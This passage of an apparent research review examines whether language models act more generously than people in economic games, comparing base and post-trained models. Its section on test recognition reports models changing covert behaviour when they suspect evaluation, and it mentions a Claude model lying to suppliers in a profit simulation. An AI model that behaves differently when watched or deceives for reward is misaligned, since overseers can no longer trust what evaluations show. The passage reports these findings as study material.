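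Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. Bin Tareaf reads this as a failure to respond to the situation. A very generous responder would do the same if, as in the ordinary game, a rejection leaves the proposer with nothing. Accepting 10 gives the proposer 90, so the pair earns 100 points, compared with 40 if the responder rejects. In Mei and colleagues' linear formula, a player with a weight of 0.5 would accept every offer. The test can show whether a model pursues its own payoff, but if the model doesn't, the test cannot distinguish generosity from inattention.

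Qwen3-32B also showed a sign of memorisation in the prisoner's dilemma. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned more than defecting in every round, whatever the partner did. The model cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as if it were following the textbook argument for defecting in the last round of an ordinary game.

Memorisation is a weak explanation for generosity above the human level, though. A model that repeated the published results would give about 28% in the dictator game, and one that repeated the textbook solution would give nothing. The only generous answer a model could easily have learned from reports of these experiments is the even split, which is the most common offer in the ultimatum game. Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the games, whether they recognised each experiment, and their answers did not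 predict how they played.

SILICA has one author, and its models are small enough to run on a home computer. R1-Distill, the only reasoning model, completed only some of the tests. The results show how badly a single experiment can mislead, but they provide little evidence about the leading commercial models.

### Games without stakes

Giving away money is evidence of generosity because the giver would have liked to keep it. A model has no use for money and normally receives none, so when GPT-4 gives away $50 of an imaginary $100, its choice is more like a statement about what a decent person would do than a sacrifice. If people also give more when the money is imaginary, comparing unpaid models with paid people exaggerates the difference between them.

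Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, tested whether payment changes how much people give. They recruited UK residents online and randomly assigned them to play with everyone paid, with one in ten paid, or for hypothetical money. The 1,195 participants who had £1 to divide gave about 42% on average, and payment made no difference to the mean. The 308 participants who had £5 to divide behaved differently.

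| Payment for a £5 game | Average gift |
|---|---|
| Everyone paid | 31.4% |
| One participant in ten paid | 42.4% |
| Hypothetical | 41.1% |

People gave about ten percentage points more at the higher stake when the money was imaginary. GPT-4 split the money evenly, giving about 19 points more than the paid group and 9 points more than the hypothetical one, so roughly half of its lead disappears when neither side plays for money. Hypothetical gifts also clustered more tightly around an even split than paid ones. *Imagine being a nice guy* likewise found that small payments made even splits less common and both spiteful and generous choices more common.

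Whether a model appears more generous than people also depends on the choice of average. More than 60% of the participants in the £1 experiment gave exactly half, so the median gift was half. A model that always splits evenly therefore gives more than the group's mean gift but the same as its median gift.

The size of the effect is uncertain because many participants did not believe the instructions. In a further experiment with 299 people, those told that payments were "hypothetical" put the chance of real money at 30% on average and gave 32.8%. Those told that "unfortunately" the money was not real put the chance at 10% and gave 40.6%. The first group's 32.8% was well below the 41.1% that people had given under similar "hypothetical" instructions in the £5 experiment. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), the published version, suggests that such misunderstandings may be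 why earlier studies found little difference between hypothetical and real money.

Johnson and Obradovich tried to give text-davinci-003 something to lose by paying it in tokens. But they did not run the same game without payment, so it is unclear whether the tokens restrained the model.

Missing stakes also cannot explain why a model chooses to be generous, because a player with nothing to lose could just as easily keep everything, and some models do. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports a game in which agents need information from one another and lose nothing by sharing it. Some of the eight models withheld it even when told to maximise the group's success.

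### When being nice lowers the score

Developers train models to succeed at tasks, so a score may be the closest thing a model has to a stake. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models played repeated games set in moral situations where the ethical choice reduced their payoff. The share of moral choices ranged from 7.9% to 76.3% across models, and no model behaved morally in every scenario. Some models made the moral choice less often when their survival in the game was at risk or the opponent did not cooperate. These results vary too much between models to support a claim about language models in general.

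In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), models rated themselves as less willing to help when helping cost more, but their choices may not match these ratings. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether models respond to the stakes of a game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*.

Six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds. In each round, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool and keeps the rest. The target is 120 units, so a fair share is 20 units per player. If the pool reaches the target, the players keep their remaining money. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining money with probability p.

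If everyone pays a fair share, each player keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of 40 × (1 − p) units, which is 36 at p = 0.1 and 4 at p = 0.9. The two options are equal at p = 0.5, and the group does better by paying only when p is higher than that. When people played the original version of this game, no group paid enough at p = 0.1, and half of the groups did at p = 0.9.

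Huynh and colleagues placed six copies of a model in each group. Four of the five models they tested contributed about a fair share at every positive level of risk, while the fifth, Grok 4.20, contributed much more. The zero-risk case is the most informative, because no catastrophe can happen and the pool pays nothing back, so a contribution costs the player and helps nobody. The table shows the average total contribution at zero risk, out of 40.

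| Instructions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-235B | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("climate account", "disaster") | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
| Neutral wording | 18.0 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 18.1 | 39.8 |
| Neutral wording, plus only your own cash matters | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 36.7 |

Concern for the other players cannot explain these contributions, because nobody gains from them. Removing the moral language changed little, so that language was not the main cause either. Adding a sentence saying that only the player's own final cash mattered cut Claude's and Gemini's contributions to almost nothing and Qwen's by about three quarters. Huynh and colleagues describe paying a fair share regardless of risk as a default.

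The models were not simply confused about the payoffs. When asked in separate calls whether paying or keeping earned more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk rose, but their contributions barely changed. Extreme caution could justify paying at low risk, but not at zero risk.

The stakes in this game were imaginary, as in the others, so it cannot show what a model would do with something real to lose. The researchers tested only one wording of the sentence about cash, ran ten games per condition, and had no version that told the models to care about the group. The experiment does show that models can keep making contributions that look generous in the usual version of a game, even when those contributions benefit nobody.

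### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it recognises that somebody is testing it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the evidence. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that leading models, when asked, could distinguish records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above chance. The UK's AI Security Institute later questioned two Claude models after their interactions. Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. However, Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was in a test 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

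A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't suspect one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that leading models very rarely write that they may be in a test, and treats this rate as a lower bound on how often they suspect it. Counting such remarks is also error-prone. *Propensity Inference* (2026) used a language model to scan transcripts for them, and a manual check found that every hit for models other than Claude was wrong or ambiguous.

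Some experiments show that models' suspicion of being tested changes their behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed thoughts about being tested in models' written reasoning, which changed how often the models acted covertly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests of this kind, reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less frequent. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers in a task called Donation Bet. Telling the models that the task was an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them.

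The evidence is mixed. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) strengthened or weakened test awareness inside models and found effects that differed in size and direction between models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also describes models that developers had trained further on documents about how tests work. These models scored as safer without ever mentioning a test, so part of the effect may not show in what models write.

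These experiments measured covert actions, safety and bias rather than gifts or cooperation. The closest evidence about niceness is that GPT-4 gave more flattering answers about itself when Salecha and colleagues told it that it was taking a personality survey. A dictator game is easy to recognise as artificial, because few users ask an assistant to split $100 with an anonymous stranger. If recognition makes models more generous, rewording the game will not remove the effect, because every version still looks like an experiment. A researcher could measure the effect by adding a note like the one in *Value Leakage* to half of the games and comparing the gifts.

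Recognising a test could also make a model act less prosocially. A model that believes it is in a simulation may conclude that lying harms nobody, which is one possible explanation for Opus 4.6's conduct in Vending-Bench.

### Findings that survive the objections

The even split in the dictator game is the result least affected by changes of wording. Einwiller and colleagues found it across ten phrasings, and GPT-4 still split evenly when Polachek and colleagues' instructions pointed out that the smallest gift would leave it with the most money. Memorised experiments don't explain the even split well either, because the published average gift is much lower. The lack of real stakes weakens the evidence most. Compared with people playing for hypothetical money, GPT-4 loses about half of its lead, and most of the Higher School of Economics models, which gave roughly 40% to 50%, would hardly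 stand out.

GPT-4's 20-point lead as a receiver in the trust game is harder to judge. Neither Einwiller and colleagues nor Brañas-Garza and colleagues studied that game, so the same correction for hypothetical money may not apply.

Very high cooperation rates that show no sign of adjusting to the partner or the payoffs are the weakest evidence of prosociality. Qwen3-14B no longer cooperated more than people once two labels were swapped, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid into a pool that could not help anyone. Rates close to 100%, such as those Li and Shirado recorded in single-round games, may also reflect a default to cooperate.

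The larger Claude models' cooperation in the last round of Affonso's prisoner's dilemma is stronger evidence. Textbooks recommend defecting in that round, so memorised text would have made the models less likely to cooperate. Opus 4.6 also almost always stopped cooperating after its partner defected, which a fixed habit of cooperating would not produce. But Affonso did not vary the wording at scale, and the models had nothing to lose by cooperating, whereas people in such experiments usually play for money.

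The differences between models are more reliable than most comparisons with people. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, the most and least cooperative models in Affonso's study, both played for imaginary points in games that economists have described many times, so missing stakes and familiar games cannot by themselves explain the 70-point gap between them. Wording could explain part of the gap, since label order affected Qwen3-14B, but it would have to favour the same model across ten games.

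## Predictions of human behaviour as a test of idealised text

The idealised text explanation is about what a model has learned about people, so researchers can examine it more directly by asking the model to predict what people will do than by watching the model play.

### From human writing to a testable forecast

The argument starts from the gap between how people act and what they write, which exists partly because people want to look good to their readers. Someone who keeps all the money in an economic game rarely writes about it, whereas advice columns, obituaries and children's stories often praise people who share. If generous acts are more common in writing than in life, a base model will give them a higher probability than they have in life. A chat model built on it then starts with a picture of an ordinary person who is more generous than the average player, and it divides $100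 as that person would.

Experiments support the claim that people care about being seen. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* describes studies in which dictators gave less when they could conceal their choice, and often took money from the other player when the rules allowed it. Some of the giving in an ordinary dictator game therefore seems to depend on having an audience, and writers usually have an audience too.

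What people say they do is still related to what they do. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* pooled data from 22 studies and found that people who reported helping others more also gave more in dictator games. This is compatible with idealised text as long as most people exaggerate. If everybody claimed to give 20 percentage points more than they do, the most generous people would still report the largest gifts, but the reports would make the population look more generous than it is.

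A model's own choice in a game is poor evidence for the idealised-text account, since post-training and imaginary money may also affect it. Asking the model to forecast what other people did avoids some of these problems. Those people usually played for real money, and a model that had memorised the published results would forecast them correctly. The table shows what each explanation implies.

| Explanation | Base model's forecasts of people | Chat model's forecasts of people |
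|---|---|---|
| Idealised text | Too kind | Too kind, unless post-training corrects them |
| Post-training | About right | Too kind, if the training changes the model's beliefs as well as its manners |
| Test artifact | About right | About right |

A chat model that predicts people will be kinder than they are therefore fits two of the explanations, and only testing a base model can distinguish them. Also, if people overestimate one another's generosity, a model could learn that error even from sincere writing.

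### GPT-4's forecasts of dictators

For *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol collected the instructions of 108 dictator games run in 12 countries, taken from 38 articles. They pasted each set of instructions into GPT-4, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and asked the model to imagine 1,000 people living in the country where the game was run and estimate how many would make each choice. Bard and Bing often misunderstood the task or repeated the same errors, so the useful results come from GPT-4.

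| Type of game | People | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (94 games): average gift | 30.6% | 42.4% |
| Dictator may also take (8 games): average gift | −16.7% | 17.6% |
| All or nothing, described as "boosting" the other player: share who were altruistic | 5% | 36.8% |
| All or nothing, described as "stealing" from the other player: share who were altruistic | 29% | 55% |

GPT-4 overestimated giving in 74 of the 94 standard games. It made large errors in both directions. In one Spanish experiment people gave 12% and GPT-4 forecast 52.5%, while in an American experiment people gave 59.6% and it forecast 17.5%.

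When dictators could take money, people on average took some, but GPT-4 predicted that they would give. It did correctly predict that fewer people would give in these games than in the standard ones, and it predicted that the word "steal" would produce the most altruism. Its predictions reflected much of how people respond to the rules and the wording, and were wrong mainly about how generous people are overall.

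Capraro and colleagues could compare the full distribution of choices for 41 of the standard games. The last row of the table covers the rest.

| Gift | People | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |
| Any other amount | 30.9% | 40.4% |

The extra people GPT-4 predicted would give everything would alone raise the average gift by 13 percentage points, about the size of its total error in the standard games. But in both sample answers in the paper, GPT-4 predicted that only 5% of people would give everything, so its average of 21.6% must come from much higher predictions in other answers. GPT-4 may have misread some of the instructions, so part of the error may be confusion rather than optimism.

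The scoring also accounts for part of the shortfall in even splits. When GPT-4 gave a range of amounts, the researchers spread the people evenly across it. For example, GPT-4 predicted that 250 of 1,000 Finns would give between €5 and €9 out of €16, which it described as about half, but the researchers recorded only 62.5 of them as giving half.

GPT-4 split the money evenly in every one of Mei and colleagues' dictator games, yet it predicted that more than a fifth of people would give nothing. If GPT-4 imitated the behaviour it predicts of ordinary people, it should sometimes have kept everything. The idealised text account could still explain the even splits if GPT-4 imitates the kind of person writers admire, but its forecasts describe a different kind of person.

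The error remained when Capraro and colleagues looked only at papers that were online before 2021, which GPT-4's training text could have included. GPT-4 could also have learned Engel's 2011 average, but it still forecast 42%.

Capraro and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's optimism could come from positive biases in the training text, or from training on human preferences that made the model as "politically correct" as possible. They could not separate the two explanations, and outsiders cannot compare GPT-4 with its base model because OpenAI has not released it. The study also did not ask people to make the same predictions, so it cannot show whether GPT-4 was more optimistic than a person would have been. The published version, *A publicly available benchmark* (2025), uses 106 instructions and adds GPT-4o, which made the same kind of error.

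### Expectations of trustworthiness

Not all later models overestimate how kind people are. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) had 20 models predict what share the receiver in a trust game would return, and compared their predictions with the human average of 37% from Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis.

Yan and colleagues showed a model the results of five earlier trust games and had it estimate the share that the next receiver would return. A program then generated five new results from that estimate and showed them to the model in a fresh prompt, and the process continued for 30 rounds. Five results are too few to outweigh the model's prior expectation, so the starting point gradually stops mattering and the estimates settle around that expectation. The researchers ran 270 of these chains for each model, from nine starting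 points between 10% and 90%.

| Model | Expected share returned, compared with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Closest match to the human results |
| GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast | Lower |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B | Two separate peaks |

Yan and colleagues do not single out any model as predicting more than people deliver. The models with two-peaked distributions seem to switch between two predictions of how a receiver behaves, so an average would describe them badly.

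If idealised text were the main influence, most models should expect too much, because developers train them on broadly similar writing. However, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast expect too little. Later training may have pushed them towards the textbook solution of returning nothing, but the study does not test this.

GPT-4.1 may have been accurate partly because it had memorised the usual figure of 37%. The prompt asked the model to imagine being a behavioural economics researcher studying this game, which could easily have led it to recall that figure. Capraro and colleagues gave GPT-4 no such role. The two studies also used different games and models, so the contrast does not show that newer models in general have become less optimistic.

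GPT-4.1's expectations of people did fit its own behaviour. Yan and colleagues had it play the receiver after seeing one earlier game, and tried to predict its returns from three starting assumptions. The typical error was 0.161 when they assumed that any return was equally likely, 0.127 when they started from the human results, and 0.119 when they started from GPT-4.1's own expectations. This is consistent with the idea that a model does what it expects people to do, although the human results predicted its returns nearly as well.

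Models that gave riskier answers on a safety benchmark had expectations closer to the human ones (the correlation between risk score and distance from people was −0.58). Safety training during post-training might therefore make a model's expectations of people less accurate. But two other benchmarks showed no significant relationship, and one correlation out of three across so few models could easily be chance.

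### Psych-201

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared base models with the post-trained models built from them, which Capraro and colleagues could not do. Researchers from many institutions contributed to their dataset, Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses by 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each entry is a written transcript of everything one participant saw and did in a session.

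A model reads the transcript and, at each point where the participant responded, assigns a probability to every possible response. Its score, called negative log-likelihood, depends only on the probability it gave the actual response, and a lower score is better. A model that gave the actual response a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22, and one that gave it 0.1 scores 2.30. Binz and colleagues tested the models on participants set aside for this purpose.

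They used three families of open models: Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. The base model outperformed its post-trained version in almost every comparison, at every size. The table gives the average disadvantage of the post-trained models in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 conventionally counts as small.

| Comparison with the base model | Average disadvantage |
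|---|---|
| Models trained to follow instructions | 0.11 |
| Reasoning models | 0.14 |
| Models trained to process images | 0.07 |
| Qwen2, trained to follow instructions | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5, trained to follow instructions | 0.04 |
| Qwen3, trained to follow instructions | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5, trained to follow instructions | 0.16 |

The gap grew with each generation of Qwen, while the base models became better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues conclude that developments in post-training are widening the gap. They measured this growth only in Qwen, so it may not hold for other developers' models.

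Overconfidence alone does not explain why post-trained models predict human behaviour worse. In experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that the answer these models rated most likely was right less often than before post-training. Because people vary, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer does badly whenever somebody chooses another. But if post-training had only made the models more confident, their most likely answers would have stayed the same and been right just as often.

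The researchers put an imaginary interview before the transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and any diagnosis, but this barely changed the accuracy of the predictions. Further training can improve them. Centaur, the Llama model that researchers had trained on psychology experiments, predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations, on tasks that were not in its training data.

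### What the gap implies for idealised text

In Psych-201, base models predict people's behaviour better than chat models do, and they improve as developers get better at training them on text. This is hard to reconcile with the idealised text account. If human writing gave a false picture of people, base models should have that picture in its least altered form and predict people worse. Much of what they learn from writing is therefore about what people do.

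The evidence falls short of a refutation for several reasons. A base model can predict people's behaviour better than a chat model and still expect too much kindness. The score also ignores the direction of an error, so a model does equally badly if it predicts too much generosity or too little. Most of Psych-201 has nothing to do with kindness. Its tasks include recognising words, remembering pictures and learning which of two options pays more. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* puts the average disadvantage of post-trained models at 0.18 in language tasks, 0.12 in reasoning and 0.06 in economic games. The gap is therefore small in the kind of experiment that matters most here.

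The transcripts also include the participant's earlier choices, so a base model that initially expected too much generosity could correct its predictions after a player kept the money for three rounds. Psych-201 therefore rewards models for learning about a person during the session, which is different from starting with accurate expectations of people.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in games that last several rounds, including bargaining, price negotiation and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They ran the same kind of comparison on games played once and on choices between lotteries.

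| Human decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games of several rounds, all decisions | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, from the second round | 82 | 4 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted human behaviour better than post-trained models when there was a history to learn from, but worse when there was none. The dictator game and the one-round prisoner's dilemma have no history, so on these results a post-trained model may well be better at predicting how strangers behave in them, although Psych-201 seems to imply the opposite.

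Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to a normative bias, meaning that post-training shifts a model from what people do towards what they ought to do. "Normative" has two meanings here. They write that raters reward cooperative and fair responses, but in the games played once they measured closeness to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player could earn more by changing only their own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means defection. Post-trained models were closer to the equilibrium than base models (an average correlation of 0.41 against 0.28), so the measurement shows a shift towards textbook strategy rather than kindness.

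The method could not have detected excessive kindness, because it scored each model by the correlation between its forecasts and the human choices. Suppose people cooperate 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in three games, and a model forecasts 50%, 70% and 90%. The correlation is perfect, although every forecast is 30 percentage points too high.

The missing experiment is to give Capraro and colleagues' dictator games to a base model and its post-trained version, and compare each model's average forecast with what people gave. If both forecasts were about 12 points too high, idealised text would be the better explanation, and if only the post-trained model's were, post-training would be. Other researchers have asked base models to play the games themselves, which answers a related question about how the models behave.

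### Crime, war and real results in the same text

Unflattering writing about people also complicates the idealised text account. Training text contains news reports, court judgments, histories and memoirs that describe fraud, abuse and war at length, as well as economics papers that report how many people give nothing in dictator games. Such writing may even exaggerate bad conduct, since newspapers report robberies but not the many people who robbed nobody. Writers also play down their own failings and dwell on other people's, so nobody can tell from first principles whether text overall makes people look better or worse than they are.

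A defender of the account can answer that a model learns different patterns from different kinds of text. Crimes appear mostly in reports about other people, while people writing about themselves tend to make themselves look good. An instruction that begins "you have $100" resembles writing about oneself, so the idealisation should be stronger in a model's own choices than in its forecasts of others. GPT-4 fits this pattern, since it gave 50% itself and forecast that others would give 42%. But the post-training explanation predicts the same difference, because developers train the assistant's own conduct most directly. People also don't always make themselves look good in writing, and some of the forum statements that Cheng and colleagues collected are confessions of harmful acts.

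A model's predictions also depend heavily on whom the prompt describes. Yan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 how much a receiver would return to different kinds of sender. Their fitted estimates were about 18% for a sender who was neither kind nor competent, 20% for one who was only competent, 35% for one who was only kind, and 45% for one who was both. The model has learned that people treat some partners much worse than others, which it would be unlikely to learn from text that only flatters people.

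Data on how people actually behaved can likewise improve a model's simulations. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model score participants in earlier experiments on traits revealed by their actions, then gave these profiles to a second model that simulated new players. In public goods, bargaining and number-choosing games, simulations using a well-chosen trait matched the human results more closely than those using no profile or an off-the-shelf character description. The human data became public after the models' training cutoff, so the models had probably not memorised the results.

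These results do not rule out a narrower version of the account, in which models have learned a lot about bad behaviour but respond to a short, neutral description of a game by writing a character who behaves better than the average player. This version is harder to test, because anyone defending it must say in advance which kind of writing a prompt resembles. One way to test it would be to put the same dictator game in a diary, a court report and an economics paper, and see whether a base model continues the diary with the largest gift.

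## Models before and after post-training, and measurements inside them

The post-training account predicts that a chat model will give and cooperate more than its base model, whereas the idealised text account predicts that the base model is already generous. Testing either account requires running both versions of the same model in the same games.

A finer test is to measure generosity after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains models on demonstrations, comes before training on preferences or rewards. Most of the increase in generosity should appear in the earlier stage if models learn it from courteous demonstrations, and in the later stage if they learn it because raters favour considerate replies.

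Researchers often assume that training on human preferences makes models cooperative. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) cites an earlier study that attributed GPT-4's human-like cooperation to this training. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), which describes odd model behaviour in the format of medical case reports, lists cooperation among the tendencies that training for helpfulness gives a model. Both claims interpret how chat models behave, but that behaviour cannot show which stage of training produced it.

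### The conduct developers aim for

Developers say publicly that they want considerate models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes a character that is honest and cares about the people Claude talks to and others its actions affect. In its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models to avoid harming others and not to flatter users.

These documents are direct evidence of what the developers intend, and they may help to explain why Anthropic's larger models cooperated at such similar rates in Affonso's games. They are weaker evidence of how the models behave, since Claude Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers when a simulation rewarded it for profit. A general instruction to care about others also does not specify how to divide $100 with a stranger. OpenAI first published the Model Spec in 2024, after Mei and colleagues had recorded GPT-4's even splits, so it cannot show what OpenAI had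 trained GPT-4 to do.

### Seven families of models compared

*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the account so far. It covers seven families of open models, with three checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) from each: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. All 21 checkpoints are small by current standards, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

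Copies of the same checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds. The models were told that there was a 99% chance of another round and that they should earn as many points as possible in the long run. The models could see the last two rounds in one condition and the last 40 in the other. Each model wrote a short rationale before choosing.

The table gives results with 40 visible rounds, at the payoffs most favourable to cooperation. The figures are percentages of cooperative choices, except in the traveler's dilemma, where they show how high the average claim was within the permitted range.

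| Game | What cooperating means | Base | After demonstrations | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Paying into a shared pool | 59.8 | 43.2 | 42.2 |
| Common resource | Taking little from a shared resource | 68.0 | 31.4 | 23.6 |
| Donation prisoner's dilemma | Paying to give the other players a benefit | 54.3 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Paying for a benefit to all when one volunteer is enough | 80.6 | 51.9 | 46.0 |
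| Assurance | Joining a project that pays only if enough players join | 87.2 | 80.8 | 85.2 |
| Traveler's dilemma | Claiming a lot, although the lower claimant gets a bonus | 39.6 | 67.2 | 62.6 |

In the seventh game, a version of the trust game with one investor and two receivers, the base models were also the most cooperative on average. The exception was the traveler's dilemma, in which two players do well if both claim a high amount, but each gains by claiming slightly less than the other. In that game, the post-trained models claimed more than the base models.

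The averages are inconsistent with the post-training account in six of the seven games. Most of the change occurred during supervised training on demonstrations. In the public goods game, cooperation fell by about 17 percentage points in that stage and by only one more point after training on preferences or rewards.

Post-trained models also responded more than base models to how much a player loses by contributing. A player who contributes one point gets 0.8 back at the highest return, losing 0.2, and 0.4 back at the lowest, losing 0.6. Between the highest and lowest returns, the average contribution rate fell from 59.8% to 57.2% for the base models and by about ten percentage points for the models at either later stage.

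Longer records had a similar effect. Across the six games with two options, raising the number of visible rounds from two to 40 lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.9 after the later training. Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop, in which a player who stops cooperating after a defection gives its partner a reason to stop too. People's contributions in public goods games fall over the rounds for a similar reason, so post-training may have made the models both less cooperative and, in this respect, more like people.

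Results from single decisions gave some support to the preference account. With no history of play, models contributed to the public good 8.6 percentage points more often after preference or reward training than after supervised fine-tuning alone, but this difference disappeared in repeated play with 40 visible rounds. Prosocial choices increased by less in the common resource game and the volunteer's dilemma, and decreased slightly in the donation game. The results varied widely between model families.

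Another result from the study bears on Affonso's last-round evidence. Liu and colleagues gave the models scripted records and told them either that the current round was the last or that another was 99% likely. In the public goods game, the models contributed 73.7% of the time in the final round and 73.2% when another round was likely. These small models kept contributing when they had no future cooperation to protect, so cooperation in a last round is weak evidence by itself that a model values cooperation.

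### Whether the base models were choosing at all

The results for each model family show that the base models' cooperation rate, which is near 60% and barely responds to the payoffs, reflects something more complicated than noise. Noise was a plausible explanation because a base model has no training in following instructions, and one that picked between two options at random would cooperate half the time in every game. The table covers the public goods game with 40 visible rounds.

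| Family | Base, highest return | Base, lowest return | After demonstrations, highest return | After preferences or rewards, highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 40.7% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 98.6% | 98.8% | 35.6% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, then Tülu 3 | 98.5% | 98.4% | 50.6% | 45.4% |
| Mistral 7B, then Zephyr | 47.9% | 47.9% | 56.8% | 90.6% |
| InternLM2 7B | 36.9% | 37.9% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
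| OLMo 3 7B | 20.3% | 4.8% | 8.5% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, then Nemotron-Cascade | 16.8% | 12.8% | 63.9% | 50.7% |

The average of 59.8% describes none of these base models. Three cooperated almost every time and four less than half the time.

The choices of Mistral's base model look closest to random. It cooperated 48% of the time at both returns, and 47% to 51% of the time in the donation game and the volunteer's dilemma. InternLM2's base model cooperated 35% to 46% of the time in all five games that give every player the same two options, even though the games reward very different behaviour.

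The three base models near 99% were not choosing at random, but they may not have been generous either. SmolLM2's base model cooperated more than 99% of the time in all five of these games. In the traveler's dilemma, however, where cooperating means claiming a lot, its average claim was only about 4% of the way up the range. A general wish to cooperate would not easily explain such low claims, but a habit of picking options by their label or place in a list could explain both results.

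The other two base models, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, distinguished between the games. Both almost never cooperated in the donation game, where cooperating always loses the player points. Both joined the assurance project at least 90% of the time, because joining benefits a player if others join too. Qwen3's base model volunteered between 82% and 98% of the time, and OLMo's volunteered less as volunteering lost it more points. A self-interested player who understood the rules would behave roughly this way, and these two models contributed least to the public good.

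If a base model already cooperates 99% of the time, post-training can lower its score but can barely raise it. The next table therefore gives the averages without the three families whose base models were near 99%. It uses the same payoffs as the first table.

| Game | All seven families: base / demonstrations / preferences or rewards | Other four families: base / demonstrations / preferences or rewards |
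|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60% / 43% / 42% | 30% / 44% / 53% |
| Common resource | 68% / 31% / 24% | 47% / 31% / 29% |
| Donation prisoner's dilemma | 54% / 16% / 12% | 23% / 19% / 16% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 81% / 52% / 46% | 67% / 58% / 59% |
| Assurance | 87% / 81% / 85% | 78% / 75% / 81% |

The right-hand column shows how much the headline result depends on three models. It is not a better estimate, because dropping families for having high-scoring base models necessarily lowers the base average. In the remaining four families, cooperation rose with each stage of training in the public goods game, fell clearly in the common resource game, and changed by less than ten points in the other games.

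Post-training therefore did not make these small models consistently more generous, contrary to what the common view predicts. It is much less certain that it made them less generous, since much of the measured drop came from base models whose cooperation may have been a fixed habit. *CoopShift* also omits the dictator game, so it cannot show whether the tendency to split money evenly appears before or after post-training.

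### One family through seven stages

Post-training includes kinds of training with very different effects. The last stage in the comparison is training on human preferences for some model families, but training on rewards for DeepSeekMath. Reward training cut DeepSeekMath's public goods contributions from 36% to 4%, while preference training raised Zephyr's from 57% to 91%.

Liu and colleagues tested all seven checkpoints of the Nemotron-Cascade family. The table gives average cooperation in five games. These exclude Trust and the traveler's dilemma, and their payoffs differ slightly from those in the main comparison.

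| Latest training | Single decision | 200 rounds, 40 visible |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.4% | 46.0% |
| Demonstrations | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Human preferences | 55.9% | 38.6% |
| Following explicit instructions | 67.1% | 53.1% |
| Mathematics problems | 65.8% | 54.2% |
| Programming problems | 61.4% | 53.4% |
| Repairing software | 62.4% | 52.0% |

The finished model cooperated about six or seven percentage points more than its base model in both settings, as the post-training account predicts. But training on human preferences does not explain the increase well, because it only returned single-decision cooperation to its starting level and lowered cooperation in long games. Training to follow explicit constraints on replies was the step that raised both rates above the base model's, and it has no obvious connection with kindness.

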